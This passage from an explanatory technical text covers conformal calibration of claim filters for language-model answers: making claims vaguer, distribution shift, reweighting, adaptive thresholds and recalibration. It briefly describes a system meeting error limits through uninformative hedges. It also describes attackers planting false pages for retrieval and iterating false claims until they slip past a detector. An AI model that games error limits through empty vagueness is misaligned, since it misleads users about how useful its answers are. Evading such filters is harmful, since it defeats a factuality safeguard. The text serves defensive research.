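The cut-off is λ, the number of sampled answers a claim must cover. The developer tests different values of λ on labelled questions with the learn-then-test method, because a claim that covers 76 of the 100 answers doesn't necessarily have a 76% chance of being true. The method doesn't require vaguer claims always to be safer. This matters because a language model writes each version separately and may introduce an error into a vaguer one. When a person checked about 50 of these claims against the sampled answers, the precision was 0.81 and the recall 0.91.

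In the experiments, Llama 3 8B answered the questions and GPT-4o wrote the vaguer versions. On two sets of factual questions, the share of correct answers stayed within the guaranteed range, near its lower end. Asked about a birthplace, Llama 3 8B answered Kiev, which was wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but removing "central or eastern" made it correct.

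On SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions, the vaguer answers were correct more often than GPT-4o's original answers, which were right 38% of the time. That comparison favours the vaguer answers, because a region is easier to get right than a city. The method also beat abstention by a large margin there, but the two are hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues matched the share of questions that the abstaining system declined with the share of sampled answers that the vaguer claims covered, and readers don't necessarily lose the same amount of information in each case.

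Because sampling and rewriting take a lot of compute, they also trained a small model to rewrite claims directly. This model made biographies more accurate, but the error limit calibrated on question answering is not guaranteed to hold for them.

### Vaguer claims in long answers

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the same idea to each claim in a long answer. When the model states low confidence in a claim, it writes several increasingly vague versions and gives its confidence in each. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a threshold, or deletes the claim if no version does.

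To compare this with deletion, they measure how much information remains. If *N* people exist in a database and *n* of them fit a claim, the information in the claim is

1 − log(*n*)/log(*N*).

"Born in London" fits 20,313 of about 12.35 million people in Wikidata and has an information score of 0.39. "Born in England" scores 0.28, and "is a person" scores 0. When answers retained the same amount of information, those with vaguer claims generally had a smaller share of false claims than those with claims deleted. Averaged over five models, making claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on other topics.

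A high threshold alone doesn't make the answers reliable. In a test on gpt-oss-120b's biographies of ten people, a threshold of 80% stated confidence reduced the share of unsupported claims from 81% to 64% and kept 76% of the information.

Goren and colleagues also offer a theorem for choosing the threshold, but it assumes that claims pooled from all the calibration answers are exchangeable with a new claim. That assumption is doubtful when errors in the same answer occur together, so calibrating on whole answers, as Mohri and Hashimoto do, would be safer.

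### Hedging everything

A system can meet any error limit by being vague enough. Under Jiang and colleagues' grading instructions, "Something" is acceptable when the correct answer is "Lion", and so is "Somebody wrote it" when the question asks for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A system that always answered like this would have an error rate of zero and would never abstain. Measuring the share of non-empty answers or surviving claims wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would be 100%.

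Real rewriters tend toward vague claims. When asked for a version it was confident in, a small trained model replaced the number of one-day internationals a cricketer had played, 10, with "a positive integer". In an example from Goren and colleagues about life under weaker gravity, a high threshold reduced the advice on architecture to "Buildings would be designed with structural elements."

Stated probabilities have the same weakness. Band and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it states its average accuracy as the probability of every claim. Their training reward does penalise this. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Forecasting 90% on the first half and 50% on the second gets an average reward of −0.51, while forecasting 70% on every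 question gets −0.61.

Developers therefore need to measure informativeness along with errors. Jiang and colleagues measured how surprising a claim is given the question, and found that surprise fell steadily as λ rose. When they only prompted a model to be less specific, its claims quickly became uninformative. The database measure of Goren and colleagues is easier to interpret, but it scores a false claim as highly as an equally specific true one, and it scores rare details highly whether or not the user asked for them. It is only useful alongside an error rate and a check that the answer still addresses the question.

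A developer could also set a minimum level of information and have the calibration procedure report failure if no threshold meets both that minimum and the error limit. *Certify or Refuse* does the same with a minimum answer rate.

Whether readers prefer the vaguer answer depends on how many errors the original contains. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of original and vaguer answers for usefulness, without telling it which was which. It preferred the vaguer answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. But in the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models that wrote the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the original in 12 and the vaguer answer in three. In many of those 12 pairs, the two answers were about equally correct, so making the claims vaguer had removed useful detail without removing errors.

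## When the questions asked differ from those used for calibration

A cut-off that met its target during calibration can miss it badly in use, even if nobody touches the model or the filter. In the example of easy and hard questions, the any-error rate was 2% on the easy 80% and 32% on the hard 20%, or 8% overall. If the mix reverses, the same cut-off gives

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 32% = 26%.

The 10% guarantee doesn't cover the new mix.

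### What can change

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of topics | Users ask about more obscure people | The error rate on each question |
| The model or its settings | A new version gives higher scores | The questions and the facts |
| The facts | Varga leaves the botanical garden | The questions, answers and scores |
| The sources | Someone plants a false page where a search tool will find it | The questions and the facts |
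| The users' behaviour | People repeat questions that got an empty answer | The model and the facts |

Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when only the mix of questions changes. This is the easiest case to correct, because the calibration labels still show how well the filter works on each kind of question.

A model update can break the guarantee even if the new scores rank the claims just as well. If an update replaced each of Varga's scores with its square root, they would become roughly 0.97, 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.55. With the old cut-off of 0.80, the filter would keep four claims instead of two, including the false one about Vienna.

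Changing a model's settings after calibration can be enough to break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small models to give a list of possible answers to a multiple-choice question, with a 90% chance that the list included the right one. They then varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest words, and the numerical precision used to store the model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, 90.2% of the lists included the right answer when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings didn't match, the average was 63.9%, and it fell to 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings.

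The damage was much smaller on other question sets, and some mismatches made the lists too cautious. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no way to predict which changes are harmful. They suggest calibrating under each combination of settings when the settings may vary, and using the most cautious threshold. This restored the target in nearly every case but made the lists longer.

When facts change, the model can give the same answer with the same scores and be wrong. For example, "Varga is director of the botanical garden" may be true in January and false in June. Planted material can mislead the detector as well as the model. If the model repeats a claim from a false page and the detector checks the claim against that page, the claim gets a high score.

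Users can also shift the data by reacting to the filter. Suppose half of the answers to hard questions are empty, but none of the answers to easy questions are, and users repeat a question until they get a non-empty answer. Each hard question is then asked twice on average, so hard questions rise from a fifth of the traffic to a third, and the any-error rate over all answers rises from 8% to 12%. The mix of questions therefore depends on the filter's cut-off.

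*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a related problem, *feedback covariate shift*, in which the distribution of new inputs depends on the calibration data. A method from 2022 restores the guarantee if the developer knows the form of that dependence. A developer may realistically know it when a program chooses the next experiment, but is much less likely to when thousands of users are asking the questions.

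### A limit that covers every shift

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the reversed mix it is 0.6, because hard questions rise from 20% to 80% of the total.

This distance limits the damage from any shift. Once the developer has fixed the cut-off, "the filtered answer contains a false claim" is an event like any other, so its probability can rise by at most the total variation distance. Averaging over the calibration sets that might have led to the cut-off gives

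any-error rate in use ≤ α + total variation distance.

With α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.6, the bound is 70%, while the actual error rate is 26%. The bound is loose because it allows for a filter that always fails on hard questions and never on easy ones. In the example, the error rates on hard and easy questions differ by only 30 percentage points, so the overall rate rises by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

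A developer can rarely calculate the bound. The distance covers questions, answers and truth labels together, so estimating it requires labels for the new questions, and a developer with enough of those could recalibrate instead. The distance also counts differences that don't affect the model's performance. If every question in June mentions an election that no January question mentioned, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even if the model handles the new questions perfectly.

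Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show that it is enough to compare the distributions of the numbers used in calibration. For a claim filter, these are the safe cut-offs, one per answer. This comparison leaves out the wording of the questions, which can make the distance between the distributions much smaller, but the safe cut-offs of new answers still depend on unknown labels.

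A simpler limit applies under covariate shift. If no question becomes more than *B* times as common, neither does any kind of error, so the any-error rate is at most *B* × α. Hard questions become four times as common in the reversed mix, so a filter calibrated to 2.5% would keep the any-error rate within 10%.

### Filters tested on shifted claims

Chen and colleagues tested claim filters under two kinds of shift. In the first test, small open models wrote the answers, but the researchers calibrated the filters on 50 of the hand-labelled GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 questions answered by the small model being tested.

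With the GPT-4 data, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially a strict one, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. Some entailment-based detectors still met the target when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they deleted many more true claims, and they behaved differently with other models. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas GPT-5 nano labelled the others, so some of the gap may come from the labels rather than the model.

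The second test imitated answers that contain convincing falsehoods. GPT-5 nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer as plausible false ones. Chen and colleagues kept a false claim only if the model classified it as one it might have produced. As the share of false claims rose, the share of error-free answers fell sharply below the target. The share of error-free answers could recover at very strict targets, but the filter then deleted a large part of the true claims.

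Planted errors add up quickly across the claims in an answer. If an answer has ten claims, each has a 10% chance of being replaced with an error, and the filter misses 30% of those errors, then 26% of answers still contain a planted error after filtering. This rises to 54% at a replacement rate of 25%, and to 80% at 50%.

Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration set as well, keeping the rate in the test answers at 25%. At a calibration rate of 10%, the filter still fell far short of its target. Raising the calibration rate to 25% restored the share of error-free answers but left many more answers empty. The detectors couldn't distinguish the planted claims from true ones, so removing them required a much higher cut-off.

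A developer wouldn't know the right rate to plan for, and overestimating it means deleting text unnecessarily. Real attackers may also be harder to handle than these tests suggest. GPT-5 nano wrote its false claims without seeing the detector's scores, but an attacker with access to the system could keep trying until a false claim got through.

### Weighting the calibration answers

A 10% limit that holds separately for easy and hard questions also holds for any mixture of the two, so a developer who has set a cut-off for each group doesn't need to know the new mix.

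Weighted conformal prediction keeps a single calibration set but counts some answers more than others. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration example a weight equal to the ratio of its probability in use to its probability during calibration. In the reversed mix, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for an easy question and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a hard one.

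Suppose the calibration set has 800 easy and 200 hard questions. The easy questions' weights add up to 200 and the hard questions' to 800, so the weighted set has the same mix as the new questions. The developer adds the new question's own weight at a safe cut-off of infinity, which replaces the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. The filter then uses the lowest cut-off for which at least 90% of the total weight belongs to answers with safe cut-offs at or below it. If the ratios are correct, the any-error rate on the new mix is again at most 10%.

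Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few hard questions now decide most of the outcome. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here this is

1,000²/(800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 1,000,000/3,250 ≈ 308.

The 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 308, so the standard deviation of the realised error rate is about 1.7 percentage points instead of 0.9.

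Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, after resampling the test data to create a known shift. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction succeeded 82.2% of the time on average, and the weighted version 90.8%.

In practice the developer has to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to tell new questions from calibration questions. If the two batches are equally large and the classifier gives a question an 80% chance of being new, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Training the classifier takes only unlabelled questions. But the method assumes that only the mix of questions has changed, so it can't correct for an updated model or a changed fact.

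Reweighting also can't make up for questions that the calibration set lacks. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and a new question has a weight above 111, the new question's share of the total weight, which is placed at infinity, exceeds 10%, and the filter deletes the whole answer. This is appropriate when the labels provide almost no information about a question, but if many questions are like this, users get little text.

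Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt the method to text. Estimating the ratios directly from prompts is impractical because texts can differ in too many ways, so they first convert each prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers and train the classifier on the embeddings. They also replace the new question's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that an extreme question's weight can't leave its own answer empty.

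One study tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary calibration, every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half. Weighting raised the median for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, while the lists of answers grew only modestly.

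Even so, the weighted version missed the target on some pairs. Its theoretical bound includes total variation terms for the scores, so it doesn't guarantee 90% on a new subject. Lin and colleagues haven't tested it on open-ended answers, and they leave shifts over time, such as knowledge going out of date, to later work.

### Gradual drift

If questions and facts change slowly, recent answers are a better guide than old ones. Barber and colleagues allow the developer to fix weights in advance, for instance 0.99 for the latest calibration answer, 0.99² for the one before and so on. For independent answers, the chance of an error-free answer falls below the target by at most

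(*w*₁ × 2*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ × 2*d*ₙ)/(1 + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ),

where *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between calibration answer *i* and the new one.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration answers and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 from each answer to the next. With equal weights, the error rate could rise by up to 10 percentage points, enough to double a 10% rate. With the declining weights, it could rise by at most about two points. But by the rule of thumb, the 1,000 answers count as only about 199 equally weighted ones, so the cut-off depends more on which answers happened to be sampled.

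If the data turn out to be exchangeable, the full guarantee still holds with these weights, because every *d*ᵢ is then effectively zero. With weights that correct for a shift in the mix of questions, the guarantee can fail if a poor classifier detects a shift that isn't there.

Barber and colleagues tested their weighted method on Australian electricity data. Over a long stretch, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target, while that of the weighted method stayed close to it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from error rates to other losses. Neither method measures how fast the data are drifting. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that, for weights chosen from the data, nobody can compute the total variation terms from a single stream.

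### Adjusting after every error

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about the shift. *Adaptive conformal inference* changes the error level used to set the cut-off after each answer:

next level = current level + γ × (α − *e*),

where *e* is 1 if the filtered answer contained a false claim and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the filter stricter, and an error-free answer raises it by 0.001. Nine error-free answers therefore cancel one error.

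The long-run limit follows from adding up these changes. The level can't fall below −γ, because at zero or below the filter deletes every claim, and the level then rises again. Starting from a level of α, the errors in *T* answers can exceed *T* × α by at most (α + γ)/γ, so

average error rate ≤ α + (α + γ)/(γ × *T*).

After 1,000 answers the average is at most 11.1%, and it approaches 10% as *T* grows. The argument doesn't rely on probability, so the bound still holds with new topics, model updates, changed facts and users who react to the filter.

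The guarantee does not cover any particular day, however. A system could make no errors for nine days and then make an error in every answer on the tenth. After a long easy period, the level may also be so high that the filter becomes strict again only after many errors, so it makes sense to cap the level.

The main obstacle is that someone has to check each answer soon after the model writes it. In electricity forecasting, the actual value becomes known without extra work, but someone has to look up where Ilona Varga took her doctorate. Checking a random tenth of the answers would also work, but it would take about 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 to guarantee the same limit of 11.1% in expectation. Relying on user complaints would not work, because users miss most of the errors that a filter is supposed to catch. If a language model does the checking, the method controls only the errors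 that this model notices.

### Refusing to certify

*Certify or Refuse* presents a procedure designed for covariate shift. Liu and colleagues use labelled old questions to assess selective risk and unlabelled new ones to assess the answer rate. The procedure reports failure if it can't prove both an error limit and a minimum answer rate.

The number of labelled questions needed depends on the *slack*, the gap between the required answer rate and the highest rate that the error limit allows. If a system could answer 65% of questions within the limit, requiring 60% leaves a slack of five percentage points. Requiring 62.5% halves the slack and roughly quadruples the number needed.

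They also prove that knowing only a cap on the ratio between new and old question frequencies isn't enough. With both targets at 50%, any valid procedure, however much data it has, will refuse at least half the time to certify some system that could exceed the required answer rate by 25 points. To avoid this problem, they divide the questions into groups in advance and assume that all questions in a group become more or less common by the same factor. If that assumption is wrong, the certificate can be wrong too, and the method's own checks may not detect this.

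In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure could certify 583 when given the true ratios, but only eight when it had to estimate them. It issued no false certificates in either case. In one setting, the procedure needed 64 times as much data to certify successfully every time when it had to estimate the ratios.

Liu and colleagues then tested a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) to questions about news articles (NewsQA). The system had to answer at least 60% of the news questions and get at most 10% of those answers wrong. The procedure refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

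Labels the procedure hadn't seen suggest that it was right. Within the 10% limit, Llama could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%, so more calibration data would not have helped. A simpler method that took its estimates at face value declared success in 99.9% of the runs with Llama, even though about 28% of the answers were wrong.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, accept that nobody can certify an error rate for an unforeseen shift, and measure how often certified thresholds fail. Their models choose among listed options, such as the topics of a news story. One version set its threshold on familiar tasks plus two others that stood in for future shifts, with a 10% limit on selective risk. They tested it on nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs for each. The error rate exceeded 10% in five of 27 tests for a model with 0.6 billion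 parameters and in three of 27 for a model with 4 billion.

When the score was the model's highest option probability and the certification stayed the same, there were 15 and five failures. A threshold on that probability doesn't carry over well between tasks with four options and tasks with 77. The better score, which a small program learned from past errors, also accounted for the number of options. At a 5% limit, the complete SHIFT-JEV system usually couldn't certify any threshold, so it declined almost every shifted question.

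### Detecting a shift without truth labels

A developer can compare new questions and their scores with those from calibration without knowing which claims are true. With a claim filter, the developer can also easily measure other signals, such as the share of claims it deletes and the share of answers it leaves empty.

Saeed and colleagues tested several alarms on streams of questions that changed halfway through. Alarms based on the model's risk score or on the distance between new and old inputs caught 97% to 100% of complete changes of topic, within about 13 questions. They missed almost every case in which the topics stayed the same but some correct answers became much more common than others. An alarm that compared how often the model chose each option caught 95% to 99% of those cases, after about 36 questions. It also went off in 6% to 10% of streams without any shift, above the intended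 5%.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the filter may still work. For example, users may move to an unfamiliar topic on which the model is still accurate. In the same experiments, distance from familiar inputs was by itself hardly better than chance at predicting individual errors, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50.

Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. Saeed and colleagues tried this on exam questions that the models got wrong with high confidence. The share of streams with an error rate above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. In another case, the share rose from 20% to 38%, because the stricter threshold removed answers without making the remaining ones more reliable.

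Some shifts cannot be detected from unlabelled data. If Varga resigns and the model keeps calling her the garden's director, the questions, answers and scores stay the same, so an alarm based only on them will respond the same way whether the claim is true or false.

### When to recalibrate

The need for recalibration is clearest when the developer changes the system. A new model, prompt, splitter, detector or temperature setting requires new calibration answers before users see the result. Doula and Mühlhäuser's findings suggest that this applies even to changes made only to save memory. Reweighting the old answers isn't enough, because a different system produced them.

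When changes are outside the developer's control, the most direct test is to check randomly chosen answers regularly. Suppose the developer checks 50 filtered answers a month and raises an alarm if ten or more contain a false claim. If the true any-error rate is 10%, the alarm goes off in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 26%, as with the reversed mix, it goes off in 87% of months. If the rate rises to only 15%, it goes off in 21% of months, so detecting small shifts requires larger samples or several months of results.

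Such checks can show that the cut-off should go up, but not how far it could come down. If a filtered answer contains false claims, the score of the highest-scoring one determines the safe cut-off for that answer. If it contains none, the safe cut-off is at or below the current one, and finding it requires labelling the deleted claims too. A developer who labels only the claims users see can therefore make the filter stricter over time without learning that it has become too strict.

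Recalibrating on a small sample again risks an unlucky calibration set. After retraining their models, Saeed and colleagues set new thresholds using 160 labelled examples per task, aiming to keep the error rate within 10% with 90% confidence. On one task, the smaller model answered 44.5% of questions with an error rate of 4.5%. On the original tasks it answered 64.5%, but 11.6% of those answers were wrong. On financial news it answered only about five of 400 questions and got two wrong.
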